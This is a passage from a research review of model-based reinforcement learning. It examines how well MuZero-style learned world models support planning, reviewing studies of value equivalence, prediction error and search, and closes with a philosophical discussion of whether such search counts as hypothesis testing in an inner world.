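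Average error also hid a failure to predict a rare event. A separate network was trained on 12,000 random moves, in which the agent almost never picked up the key. When the agent reached the key, the network predicted 0.19 for "carrying", where anything below 0.5 counts as "no". Every imagined path to the goal therefore stopped at the door, and the agent never succeeded. Yet the network's average error on "carrying" was 0.070, slightly lower than the 0.080 of a network that planned fairly well.

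Wang and colleagues knew which numbers mattered because they had designed the world, but their attempt to learn this from data failed. They trained a value function on a learned model and measured how much the estimated value changed when they altered each number. This method gave 39% to 42% of the weight to irrelevant numbers, and the resulting measure was no better than total error. The failure affects value prediction as well as evaluation, because a model trained on badly estimated values will learn to keep the wrong details.

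### Errors that all plans share

With image-based models, nobody can list the relevant numbers, but researchers can still compare the plans a model chooses. Suppose two plans would end 4 and 5 units from the goal. A model that predicts distances of 14 and 15 is wrong by 10 each time but ranks the better plan first. A model that predicts 4.6 and 4.4 is wrong by only 0.6 each time but ranks the worse plan first.

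Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, split the error for a set of plans from the same starting point accordingly:

average squared error = (error shared by all plans) + (error in the differences between plans)

The study tested four kinds of model on four tasks. In 14 of the 16 combinations, the error shared by the predictions for all plans was larger than the error that differed between plans. The simulator's true outcomes were then used to correct one part of the error at a time. In six of those 14 combinations, correcting the smaller part improved the ranking of plans more. But in a separate test with LeWorldModel, correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks. Shared error can still do harm, because a large enough shift in every prediction can change which plan seems to end nearest the goal.

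Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, asked when further training improves the choice of plan. Models are difficult to compare because a better model usually also leads the search to different plans. The team therefore fixed 128 candidate plans for each situation and ran every one in the simulator, so that all models chose from the same plans and the result of each plan was known.

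Further training of two kinds of state-predicting model reduced prediction error in all 18 combinations of model, task and training method. In two of these combinations, error on the development data fell by the same 23%, but the benefit to planning was very different. In Push-T, the extra training closed 57% of the gap between the plans the model had been choosing and those it would have chosen if it had known the true outcomes. In a task with a cube, it closed 8%, too little to distinguish from no effect.

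The error that remains after the best possible shift and rescaling of a model's scores tracked plan choice more closely than ordinary prediction error did. Reductions in this remaining error had a rank correlation of 0.82 with improvements in the choice of plan, compared with 0.61 for reductions in ordinary prediction error. The team's preregistered measure, how often a model puts two plans in the right order, reached 0.73. A correlation of 0.61 is still substantial, so lower prediction error usually went with better choices in these models.

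Lu and colleagues also averaged the scores of three separately trained copies of a model, so that errors that differ between the copies partly cancel out. This improved the choice of plan in 12 of the 18 combinations without improving the training. When the agents acted on their plans, success in Push-T rose from 89.6% to 92.0%, but the average gain over nine planned comparisons was half a percentage point.

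### Where accurate states do help

Accurate state predictions can still help a planner. Min and colleagues replaced LeWorldModel's predicted outcomes with encodings of the actual outcomes, which a perfect state-predicting model would supply. The rank correlation between the model's scores and the true distance from the goal rose from 0.46 to 0.98 in a reaching task and from 0.19 to 0.63 in Push-T, but stayed near zero in the cube task. The problem in the cube task is the score, which compares the encoding of the outcome with the encoding of the goal. Perfect state prediction cannot fix this, but replacing the score with a learned value might.

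Other changes to state-predicting models do help on cube tasks, so LeWorldModel's results are not the limit of what state prediction can achieve. *ATM* measured how accurately a small network could recover the agent's action from the encodings before and after it. Across a pool of models, this accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.81 with planning success, compared with 0.50 for prediction loss. When Chen and colleagues trained LeWorldModel to make actions recoverable from real transitions, its success rose from 74% to 84%. Using only imagined transitions raised it to just 78%, because a model can encode actions in imagined transitions differently from how they appear in real ones. *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) redesigned the step from one hidden state to the next, which raised success on the benchmark's cube task from LeWorldModel's 67.3% to 94.0%.

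The kind of state the model predicts also matters. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) compared models that used the same network to predict either the next hidden state or the whole observation, part of which was random noise. The models that predicted hidden states degraded less as the noise and the number of planning steps increased, and the difference was largest at 25 steps.

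Predicting intermediate states may help a planner construct candidate plans but not score them. In *Fast-JEPA* (2026), using predicted intermediate states to construct candidates gave a success rate of 96.3%, compared with 94.4% for an alternative that didn't use them. Scoring the finished candidates by working through the intermediate states gave 96.1%, no better than predicting the final state directly, and took about twice as long overall.

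Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, show that good value predictions can make up for poor state predictions. They tested agents on three simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 could earn high rewards even when their imagined hidden states were badly wrong after a few steps. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then removed TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy predictions and planned with what was left. The agent did as well as before where its imagined states had been accurate, but its reward dropped sharply in two of the tasks with image inputs, where those states had been inaccurate. Either accurate states or good values and policies could therefore support planning on these tasks.

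Vakalis (2026), in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, warns of the opposite mistake, trusting a model because its rewards and values look right. In a running task, five sizes of TD-MPC2 all predicted reward with small errors, but the largest earned almost nothing, and its predicted hidden states were far less accurate than the others'. Across the five models, hidden-state error had a rank correlation of −0.90 with the score, compared with −0.30 for reward error and −0.10 for value error.

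This is weak evidence against value prediction because it comes from five models and one task, and the largest model planned well on four related tasks. That model's value error was also more than twice that of any other model, so the value check did detect the failure. Vakalis reports that dividing the reward and value errors by the typical spread of each quantity recovers the correct ranking. Raw value errors can therefore be hard to compare between models.

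### What would settle the dispute

Most of these studies compare state-predicting models with one another. They show that prediction error is an unreliable guide to planning, but not that training on values alone would have been better. *VPFlow* makes that comparison, but its variant had to evaluate imagined states without having been trained on them.

A decisive experiment would change only the training target, comparing a model that predicts values, one that predicts hidden states with protection against collapse, and one that does both. All three would use the same network, recordings and search, with equal tuning effort. Each would also have a value function trained on its own imagined states. The researchers would test the models on fixed sets of plans, as Lu and colleagues did, and then let the agents act, because a model that picks good plans from a fixed set can still lead a search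 to bad ones.

They would also have to vary network size and the amount of data. The value-only model should have its largest advantage in small networks if Grimm and colleagues are right about limited capacity, and adding state prediction should help most when data are scarce if Ye and colleagues are right about weak training signals. Both could be right, so the model with both targets is the most informative one to test. If it plans as well as the value-only model even in small networks, designers lose little by adding state prediction. If it falls behind only in small networks, the choice of target depends on how large a network the designer can use.

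## Does MuZero's training produce a value-equivalent model?

MuZero's training does not guarantee a value-equivalent model. Grimm and colleagues proved a link between the training and value equivalence only for the policy that the agent already follows, and their bound on the error is loose. High scores don't prove that the model is value-equivalent either, because an agent with a good policy network can play well even with a poor model.

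He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, therefore tested the models themselves. MuZero's original model cannot represent chance events, so they chose three environments without them: the pole-balancing task Cart Pole, Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, and the Atari game *Breakout*. They trained 30 agents in Cart Pole, 30 in Lunar Lander and 20 in *Breakout*, and saved the networks at many points during training.

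### Comparing predicted rewards with real ones

To test a model, the team encoded a real state, fed the model a sequence of H actions and recorded the rewards it predicted. They then worked out the rewards that the same actions earn in the real environment. The value error is the difference between the two discounted totals:

value error = | Σₖ₌₁ᴴ γᵏ⁻¹ (real rewardₖ − predicted rewardₖ) |

If the real rewards for three steps are 1, 0 and 1, and the model predicts 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, the undiscounted totals are 2 and 1.8, so the error is 0.2. To test a model on a whole policy, the team averaged the difference over the action sequences the policy would choose, then took the absolute value of that average.

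Errors can cancel in this measure, as they can in value equivalence. But the measure stops after H steps and omits the value of what follows, so a model can be proper value equivalent and still fail on it, as the model of the two-state ring would. This can't explain MuZero's failure, because MuZero's loss penalises every wrong reward separately.

The easiest test uses the agent's own policy, in states from its own games, with rollouts no longer than those used in training (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in *Breakout*). The errors were close to zero for the shortest rollouts but grew steadily with rollout length in all three environments. He et al. conclude that the models are not fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected their training data.

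### Unfamiliar actions and later policies

The team next tried all 256 possible action sequences in each environment, using sequences of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two. They ranked the sequences by how likely the behaviour policy was to choose them. The model's error tended to be larger for less likely sequences, in every environment and at every stage of training. This pattern seemed to strengthen as training went on, possibly because the policy became more predictable and so produced less varied data.

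A sensible agent would not try most of those 256 sequences, so large errors on them might do little harm. A more informative test uses the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later, better policies. The effect was weaker in *Breakout*, perhaps because policies hardly differ in the rewards they earn over five steps. When the rollouts were extended to 50 steps, the errors were much larger and the mismatch between models and policies was easier to see.

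Errors about better policies matter most because planning is meant to find a policy better than the current one. In Grimm's three-state example, a model that undervalued only the best policy led the agent to choose the worse action. Similarly, if an early MuZero model gives a good plan a low value, a longer search will not find that plan.

Related errors occur in the value estimates of TD-MPC2, the control agent that predicts hidden states as well as rewards and values. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a test on a simulated running dog, where TD-MPC2 estimated the values of a much stronger agent's actions. A version trained without its planner gave every episode nearly the same value, which was far too low. A version trained with its planner still underestimated the values, but by much less, because the planner's random sampling had exposed it to more kinds of action.

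Values can also be far too high. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared TD-MPC2's value estimates for its learned policy with the returns that policy earned. The estimates were 15% too high for a simple hopping robot, 231% too high for a trotting dog and 2,159% too high for a running humanoid. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between two policies. The planner chooses the actions that produce the training data, but the value function estimates returns for a separate policy network. If that network favours a bad action with an inflated value, the planner may never take the action, so the error goes uncorrected. Keeping the policy network closer to the recorded actions took fewer than ten lines of code and improved performance, especially on humanoid tasks. MuZero should have less of this problem because its value targets come from games played with its own search.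 Still, TD-MPC2's overestimates show that adding a state-prediction loss does not by itself make an agent's values reliable for unfamiliar actions.

### Searching without the policy prior

A search with a perfect model could try any action and would need guidance only to save time. To find out how far MuZero's model falls short of this, He and colleagues gave every action in the tree search the same prior probability, so that the policy network no longer influenced which actions were tried. They also replaced the value network's estimate at the end of each branch with the total reward the model predicted for a series of random actions. The outcome of this "free search" depends almost entirely on the model. For comparison, they ran the same search with the true rules of each environment.

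In Cart Pole, free search with the learned model worked to some degree after some training, but it did much worse than free search with the true rules, however many simulations it ran. In Lunar Lander and *Breakout*, it failed completely.

The team then restored the policy prior but still left out the value network. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, search with the learned model now did better than the policy network alone, but the improvement was small compared with that from search with the true rules. In *Breakout*, more simulations raised the score, but never above the policy network's.

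Free search is a demanding test of the model. It looked up to 16, 128 and 32 steps ahead in the three environments, although the models were trained on rollouts of only 10, 10 and 5 steps. It also used random actions, on which the models were least accurate. In MuZero's normal search, the value network evaluates the end of each branch, so the model does not need such long rollouts. The same agents played substantially better with normal search than without search throughout training. The failure of free search therefore shows that the model cannot replace the environment, but not that normal search is useless. He and colleagues point out, though, that the benefit of normal search may come from the value network as much as from the model.

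The experiment also revealed another function of the policy prior. In AlphaZero, which has a perfect simulator, the prior mainly saves time, and a search without it should catch up if it runs long enough. With the true rules, unguided search quickly closed the gap with guided search as the number of simulations rose, but with the learned model the gap persisted. He and colleagues suggest that this is because the prior learns to imitate the behaviour policy, and so leads the search towards actions for which the model is accurate. When they checked this in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps, the imagined sequences had smaller value errors in guided search than in unguided search.

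*Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by proving a bound on how much a search policy can truly improve on the behaviour policy. The bound includes penalties for straying from familiar actions and for errors in the value estimates. A search that isn't kept close to the behaviour policy can drift to regions where the estimates are high only because there is little data.

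An agent that searches mainly among the actions it already favours avoids many of its model's errors, but it is also less likely to discover a good action that it has never tried.

### What planning contributes

If planning with the model adds so little, MuZero's success needs another explanation. He and colleagues conjecture that learning the model mainly helps by improving the networks. Training them to predict rewards, values and policies several steps ahead may give them a better representation of the situation, whether or not the agent then plans well with the model. Consistent with this, Anand and colleagues found that predicting values several steps ahead helps even a model-free agent.

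Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues at DeepMind had already measured what planning contributes to MuZero in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They switched parts of its search on and off in eight tasks: three simulated bodies to control, three maze or adventure games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a small 9×9 board. MuZero uses search to compute its training targets and to choose moves, both during training and in later evaluation. The scores below are medians over the tasks, scaled so that an untrained network scores 0% and full MuZero scores 100%.

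| Where the agent uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, and the model predicts only one step ahead | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Moves during training only | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and moves at evaluation | 100% |

Most of the gain came from using search during training, which produced better targets and led the agent into more informative situations. These figures also weaken the conjecture that the model helps mainly by enriching the networks. The agents in the second, third and fourth rows all shared that benefit because they learned to predict five steps ahead, yet the agent that used search for both purposes scored more than 20 points higher than those that used it for only one. The difference between the first two rows is harder to interpret because those agents differed both in their search and in how far ahead their models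 predicted.

The medians hide large differences between tasks:

| | Targets only | Training moves only | Both, no search at evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | −0.1% | 27.7% | 32.6% |
| Sokoban | 69.4% | 0.0% | 88.1% |
| Small-board Go | 48.8% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 46.0% | 57.7% | 92.5% |
| Minipacman (a simplified version) | 67.6% | 104.9% | 96.8% |

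Acrobot and Go were the only tasks in which search at evaluation made a large difference. Against a Go program that plays at a strong amateur level, MuZero won 72% of its games with search and 40% without it. In Minipacman, an agent that used search only to choose its training moves did slightly better than full MuZero.

When Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to two steps during training, the agents still learned reasonably good policies, even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper trees helped in those two games. Shallow search suits a model whose errors grow with the length of the rollout. But because it works this well, good scores in many popular test environments are weak evidence that a model is accurate far ahead.

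### When the model is not to blame

Hamrick and colleagues also tested trained agents with a larger search budget than the one used in training. With 625 simulations per move, the median score fell 4.7 percentage points below the score with the normal budget, as expected if the model's errors accumulate. However, replacing the learned model with the real simulator raised the median by only about two points. *Ms. Pac-Man* was an exception. Its score more than doubled, but its simulator contained information that the agent could not see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. In most of these tasks, even a perfect model would therefore have done little to improve the trained agent's choice of moves.

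Another experiment replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the policy prior. Performance collapsed, even with the real simulator. The simulator makes no errors, so the value network must have caused the failure by overvaluing some actions that the agent rarely takes. Free search in the experiments of He and colleagues did not use the value network, so it failed for a different reason. MuZero's model and value network are therefore both unreliable for unfamiliar actions, and the policy prior protects the agent from the errors of both.

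The same weakness limited how well agents performed in new mazes. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on others. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, and then scores dropped sharply. Searching with the simulator instead helped more, mainly for agents that had trained on few mazes, but scores levelled off well below those of agents trained on the new kind of maze. Accurate predictions of where the ghosts will go are of limited use if the value network's estimates are poor for positions in an unfamiliar maze.

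### Adding a reconstruction loss to MuZero

Hamrick and colleagues retrained MuZero with a reconstruction loss on future observations to test whether these results depend on its narrow training targets. They did this in five of the eight tasks (Minipacman, Sokoban and the three simulated bodies) and for three of the variants: search used only for targets, search used for targets and training moves, and full MuZero.

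Adding the reconstruction loss hardly changed final performance, but learning took off sooner in all of the five tasks except the humanoid. The clearest effect on a final score was in Acrobot, where the agent that used search only for its training targets had scored −0.1%, no better than an untrained network, and now began to earn rewards. Hamrick and colleagues infer that this agent's original model was so poor that errors accumulated over several steps. They conclude that reconstruction makes the model more faithful to the environment but leaves the role of planning much the same.

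Guei, Ju and colleagues later made a similar comparison in five games (*Demystifying MuZero Planning*, 2024). They measured playing strength by Elo rating in the board games, relative to 1,000 for the agent without a decoder, and by average score in the Atari games.

| | Without decoder | With decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Small-board Go | 1,000 | 1,089 |
| Gomoku (five in a row) | 1,000 | 1,049 |
| *Breakout* | 383 | 359 |
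| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 3,733 | 4,529 |
| *Pong* | 20.1 | 19.7 |

The differences go in both directions and are probably mostly noise. In Go, the rating ranged from 919 to 1,131 when only the weight of the decoder's loss changed, with no clear trend.

Both studies trained their agents extensively and tested them mainly on tasks they had trained for. Their results do not conflict with those of EfficientZero and Anand et al., where extra losses helped when data were scarce or levels were new. Neither study repeated the ranking of familiar and unfamiliar action sequences. He et al. suspect that richer training targets would make a model more accurate on unfamiliar sequences when data are limited, but they did not test this.

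### Why chance events can mislead the loss

The errors so far arose in environments where a perfect model would also have had the lowest possible loss. Chance events can break that link if the model has built-in randomness, as in the coin toss between states worth 0 and 1, where the correct model has a higher loss than some wrong ones. Voelcker and colleagues trace the problem to an extra term. Their analysis of a single step implies that the average loss has three parts:

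average loss = (model's average value − real average value)² + variance of the model's values + variance of the real values

Training cannot change the last part. Training is meant to reduce the first part, but it can also lower the loss by reducing the second part, which pushes the model to be less random than the world. In the coin toss, the second part adds 0.25 to the loss of the correct model and nothing to the loss of a deterministic model.

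The correction requires at least two samples from the model. Training compares their average with the real outcome and then subtracts an estimate of how much that average varies from one draw to the next. For the correct model of the coin toss, two samples give an average loss of 0.375, and the correction subtracts 0.125:

| Model | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct coin toss | 0.5 | 0.25 |
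| Always a state worth 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always a state worth 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The two models with the right average now tie for the lowest loss, as they should under value equivalence.

MuZero trains the value network with the same loss, which causes another problem. Suppose the model is already perfect and its imagined toss leads to the good state. The real toss in the recording is independent of the imagined one, so it led to the good state only half the time. The average target for the good state is therefore 0.5 when it should be 1. Likewise, the average target for the bad state is 0.5 when it should be 0, so the loss pulls the two values together. Subtracting the variance does not fully solve this, because it guarantees only that the average over both states is right, and planning requires the value of each. Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected loss only for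 the model and training the value network in the ordinary way, from real states or from steps within the model.

In 1,000 small, randomly generated environments, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except when the environments were nearly deterministic. In seven tasks with a simulated humanoid or dog, correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved the humanoid's performance but made little difference to the dog's. The dog did better with stochastic models than with deterministic ones, even though the simulator is deterministic. This may be because randomness makes it harder for the value network to exploit the model's mistakes.

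MuZero's original model is deterministic and has neither flaw. The 2022 version, which handles chance events, uses a stochastic model, but according to Voelcker and colleagues, its designers did not change the loss to account for the randomness.

Adding a state-prediction loss to a deterministic model can conflict with the value loss. Suppose a robot is equally likely to pass a post on the left, encoded as −1, or on the right, encoded as 1, and both outcomes are worth 1. Hitting the post, encoded as 0, is worth 0. A deterministic model that minimises the squared state-prediction error predicts the average encoding, 0, which has a value of 0 although the robot never hits the post. The value loss pushes the model towards an encoding worth 1. Voelcker and colleagues show that the two losses agree only if the value function is linear in the encoding, so that the value of an average is the average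 of the values. However, they found the state-prediction loss necessary for worthwhile results on the humanoid, so its benefits can outweigh this conflict.

### Why search still works in Go

MuZero's strength in Go seems hard to reconcile with a model that is inaccurate outside familiar play, since its search matched search with AlphaZero's perfect simulator even at a hundred times the usual time per move. Guei and colleagues come closest to replicating the earlier tests, and their experiments include board games. They confirm that the model's predictions of values and policies generally get worse as the rollout gets longer, and that errors are larger in positions from early training games, which the final agent no longer reaches.

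They also point out that this may not spoil the search, because the tree search averages the values of many imagined positions. If the true value is 0.6 and three predictions are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, their average is correct even though each prediction is wrong. In Go, averages over 15 or 30 successive positions were much more accurate than single values. In Gomoku, the errors stopped growing after a while. In *Pong*, averaging made no difference because the values were consistently off in the same direction. But the errors stayed within a narrow range, and errors shared by all actions need not change which action the search chooses.

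The Gomoku experiments also tested MuZero's predictions when its search continued past the end of a game. The predicted values still matched the result about ten imagined moves after the game was over.

Guei and colleagues then varied the number of simulations per move. More search improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in *Pong*, which the agent had already mastered. In *Breakout* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. They suggest that the accumulated errors in those games eventually became too large for averaging to correct.

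This answers only part of He and colleagues' objection. The averages came from recorded games, in which the agent had chosen the moves itself. Averaging removes errors that scatter around the truth, but if a model rates every continuation of an unfamiliar move 0.3 too high, the average is also 0.3 too high. In ordinary play, the policy prior keeps most unfamiliar moves out of the search tree. AlphaZero's search also uses a prior, so MuZero can match AlphaZero with a model that is accurate only for the moves a strong player would consider.

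Scale may also partly explain the difference between the findings. The hidden states in the tests by He and colleagues contained 8 numbers for Cart Pole and 10 for Lunar Lander, thousands of times fewer than in the full-size Go program. Cart Pole's state can be described with only four numbers, so the small size of the hidden state is unlikely to explain the errors there, but a much larger network with far more training might still generalise better. Go would also need a different measure of error, because it has no rewards before the end of the game, which makes a sum of predicted rewards uninformative.

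Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by replacing the policy prior with a uniform one in the full-size versions of MuZero and AlphaZero, keeping their value networks, and increasing the thinking time. If MuZero still matched AlphaZero, its model of Go would have to be accurate well beyond the moves it usually plays. If it fell behind, the prior must have been masking the model's errors in Go, as it did in Cart Pole.

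## Does searching such a model test hypotheses in an inner world?

MuZero's search can choose better actions than its policy network would alone, even though its model is unreliable for unfamiliar actions. This sounds like a Popperian creature, which rejects bad actions internally before trying them. Whether the description fits depends on what counts as a hypothesis and how much an inner world must have in common with the outer one. MuZero easily meets some of the standards that philosophers and psychologists have suggested, but its training does not guarantee that it meets the rest.

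### A model that works like the thing it models

The psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, suggested that an organism may carry a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions in its head. To think with such a model, a person translates an external process into symbols, reasons from these to further symbols, and translates the result back into a prediction or an action. An engineer can find this way that a bridge design is too weak without building the bridge and sending a train over it.

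Craik required a model to have a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates, meaning that the model works the same way as the process in the respects that matter at the time. It does not have to look similar. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it adds oscillations of different frequencies to give the height of the tide.

A printed tide table can give the same heights, although no part of it corresponds to an oscillation. Value equivalence alone does not distinguish a model whose parts correspond to parts of the environment from one that, like the table, only gives the right values. In the two-state ring, for example, a model in which each state led only to itself gave the right values but got every transition wrong, so it is closer to the table.

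Craik accepted that every model breaks down somewhere, so MuZero's model can still count as a model in his sense even though its search can continue past checkmate. But he warned that a symbol is liable to mislead if it represents two distinct types of thing, and a value-equivalent model may use one hidden state for two different situations if they have the same value.

### From gut feelings to internal experiments

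Dennett's requirements are weaker. In *Kinds of Minds*, he suggests that a creature can filter its options through bodily reactions such as fear or nausea. An infant who has never fallen will refuse to crawl onto a sheet of glass above a drop. A rat that has been sick after eating a new food will avoid anything that looks and smells like it. Neither needs to picture what would happen. By this standard, Dennett counts mammals, birds, reptiles, fish and even many invertebrates as Popperian.

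In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) describes the simplest of these creatures as ranking their options by the feelings each one immediately arouses. The rat's aversion protects it, but an experimenter can easily trick the rat because it has only a "cheap substitute for a more comprehending model".

Godfrey-Smith objects that Dennett's standard for a Popperian creature is too low. If any filter based on experience were enough, an animal that had learned only to associate a bell with food would qualify. A Popperian creature has to produce an option and then test it by working out its consequences, and keeping these two stages separate may require causal reasoning. Suppose an animal sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. If it learns only the association, it will look for fruit the next time the wind blows, but if it understands the cause, it can shake the branch itself, even though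 it has never done so before. Godfrey-Smith recounts that Alex Taylor and colleagues gave a puzzle of this type to New Caledonian crows and two-year-old children, and only the children solved it. Godfrey-Smith thinks it is unclear whether any nonhuman animal is Popperian in this stricter sense.

### When an inner state stands for something outside

An inner world also needs states that represent something in the outer one. Structural representation is one influential account of how they could do so. Artiga (2026) defines it roughly as a mechanism that uses a structural correspondence between its internal states and some domain to accomplish a task. On a road map, for example, distances between dots correspond to distances between towns, and travellers use this correspondence to choose a route.

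It matters that the mechanism uses the correspondence, because otherwise the label would apply too widely. William Ramsey complains in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that "representation" has come to mean little more than an "inner" or "causally relevant" state. By that standard, every hidden state in every neural network is a representation. Ramsey compares this habit to early Copernican astronomy. In the old theory, solid spheres carried the stars around the Earth. Copernicus kept the spheres even though they no longer explained anything once the Earth turned and the stars stood still.

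Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, argue that structural similarity can be the "fuel of success", meaning that an organism may succeed because the similarity holds. They distinguish such representations from mere detectors. A smoke alarm, for example, responds to smoke but contains nothing like a plan of the building.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea makes a point that bears directly on value estimates. An internal quantity can rise and fall with a quantity in the world, as a fuel gauge's reading does, and the rest of the system can respond to it systematically. But this is not yet a structural representation, because no relation between internal states stands for a relation between things outside. Shea contrasts this with the map in a rat's hippocampus, where each "place cell" is active in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate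 one another, so a chain of activity can trace a route before the rat sets off.

These standards are contested. Artiga doubts that the concept of structural representation can, under any interpretation, play the role that recent philosophers give it. Others hold the more permissive view that anything can represent anything if it serves its user's purpose. MuZero's model would meet that standard wherever it helps the agent choose well.

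Taken together, the sources suggest four conditions for an inner world in which an agent can test hypotheses:

- The model answers "what if" questions about actions that the agent does not take.
- Its states correspond to states of the world, and this correspondence helps to explain the agent's success.
- A test can go against the agent's first guess.
- The agent can use the model for purposes other than its present goal.

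The last condition is based on the rats that learned the layout of the empty maze before they had any use for it. None of these writers proposes exactly this list or applies it to MuZero, so the list and the conclusions below are this report's own analysis.

### One imagined move, from proposal to rejection

Suppose that MuZero is at a junction in *Ms. Pac-Man*. The corridor on the left is full of pellets, but a ghost is approaching from beyond the next corner. The policy prior is 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first simulation gives left a value of 0.6. The second goes further down the same branch, where the ghost would be closer, and returns 0.2. All later simulations on the left return 0.1, while every simulation on the right returns 0.5. Applying MuZero's selection formula, and counting an untried action's value as 0, gives this search:

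| Simulations so far | Visits to left | Average for left | Visits to right | Average for right | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | – | Left |
| 3 | 3 | 0.30 | 0 | – | Left |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 0 | – | Right |
| 5 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | Right |
| 20 | 8 | 0.18 | 12 | 0.50 | (search ends) |

After four simulations, left has a score of 0.60 and right has a score of 0.75, so the search tries right for the first time. By the end it has visited right more often than left, so an agent that picks the most visited action will go right. The policy network and the first value estimate both favoured left, so the search has reversed the agent's initial preference.

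The search may never try an action that the prior rates very low, so the result depends on the prior not ruling out too many actions. Dennett describes a similar weakness in human thinkers, who may reject a hypothesis because they dislike its "smell". He suggests that creative thinkers learn to withstand this reaction long enough to test the idea.

MuZero also doesn't separate proposing from testing as cleanly as Godfrey-Smith has in mind. The policy prior proposes actions, and the predicted rewards and values test them, but all these predictions come from the same hidden states. Training also pushes the prior to match the results of earlier searches. If it matches them completely, the search will only confirm what the prior already recommends. The agent would then act more from habit, although its habits would come from imagined trials as well as real ones.

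### What if the agent went on?

The dynamics function g accepts any action in any hidden state, so it always produces an output. With the eight actions of *Ms. Pac-Man*, there are 32,768 five-step sequences from a single junction. The model can make predictions for all of them, although the agent has tried very few, so it is more than a stored list of scored manoeuvres. Its predictions are less reliable for unfamiliar sequences, however, which helps to explain why search failed in two of three environments when He and colleagues removed the networks that guide it.

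A different problem can arise even when the model fits its training data perfectly. Suppose that whenever the agent goes left, a ghost has a 50% chance of appearing at the next corner. The agent always turns back if it sees the ghost, which is worth 0.4, and otherwise always goes on, which is worth 1. Going on when the ghost is there would be worth 0.

In the recorded games, "left, then on" always ends well, because the agent goes on only when the corridor is clear. During training, the model receives the actions but not the frame that shows whether the ghost has appeared, so it learns that "left, then on" is worth 1. An agent that went left and then on regardless would average only 0.5. The best strategy after going left is to look before deciding, which is worth 0.7. But the search finds a continuation that the model values at 1, so it rates left close to 1 and chooses it over a safe route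 worth 0.8.

Statisticians call this confounding. The model has learned that going on is a sign of safety, but not what going on would cause. The animal that waits for the wind makes a similar mistake. The problem does not arise in a game without chance events if the first hidden state captures the whole situation, because the agent's later actions then give no new information about the environment. A model can also avoid the problem by representing chance events separately from the agent's actions.

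### A scale or a map?

On its own, MuZero's value output resembles the fuel gauge more than the rat's map. But the dynamics function also links hidden states through actions, and the search follows these links. If the link labelled "left" joins a state that stands for the junction to one that stands for the corridor, the search is using a structural representation, in which a relation between internal states takes the place of a relation between places.

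Value equivalence does not require the links to be correct, as the model with impossible diagonal moves shows. An agent using such a model succeeds because the model's values match the world, although its transitions do not. MuZero's training is somewhat stricter because it penalises each wrong reward separately. In a world without chance events, a model that correctly predicted the rewards of every action sequence would have to distinguish any two situations in which some sequence yields different rewards. But MuZero trains on only five steps at a time, using sequences that the agent played, and in board games it does not predict rewards. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether its hidden states correspond to real situations.

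MuZero does worst on the remaining condition, which is that the model can be used for goals other than the current one. Its reward and value predictions are tied to the game score, so they would not help if the goal changed to reaching the top corner of the maze. Some knowledge does carry over to new tasks. In the robot-arm tests by Anand and colleagues, MuZero did better than a model-free agent on tasks it had not practiced, though far worse than on its training tasks.

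This condition may be too strict for calling something a model. Kelvin's machine predicts only tides, and Craik called it a model. The condition is more reasonable for calling something a world, since people normally expect a world to contain more than the answer to one question.

### Yes: the search can refute a hypothesis

The best argument for a positive answer is that MuZero tests the claim that left is the better move, and does not have to test the claim that a ghost is behind the corner. The claim about the move can be false, and the search can reject it before the agent loses a life.

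Dennett requires only that the filter contain accurate information about the world in a form that can rule out bad options. MuZero acquires this information from real games. David Silver describes the model as an internal fiction that must match reality in its results, which fits Dennett's view well.

The hypothesis also contains more than a single score for the whole plan. In Atari, the model predicts a reward for each imagined step, so a plan such as "left, then up" includes a forecast of when points will arrive. If the agent carries out the plan, the actual reward at either step can differ from the forecast, and training then corrects the model.

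A defender of this answer can accept that the model does not represent ghosts as such. A sailor who uses a tide table to reject a noon departure has tested a hypothesis about sailing at noon, even if the table contains nothing about the moon. This defence shows that the agent tests its choices internally, but it gives up much of what "inner world" suggests, because the model may be closer to a tide table than to a world.

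### No: the search is a deeper value function

The opposing argument starts from the fact that the search rejected left because of a low value, which the prediction function f computed from an imagined hidden state. The network that made the first guess also produced the evidence against it, and the search received no new information about the game. On this view, the imagined steps are extra layers of computation that improve a rough estimate of value.

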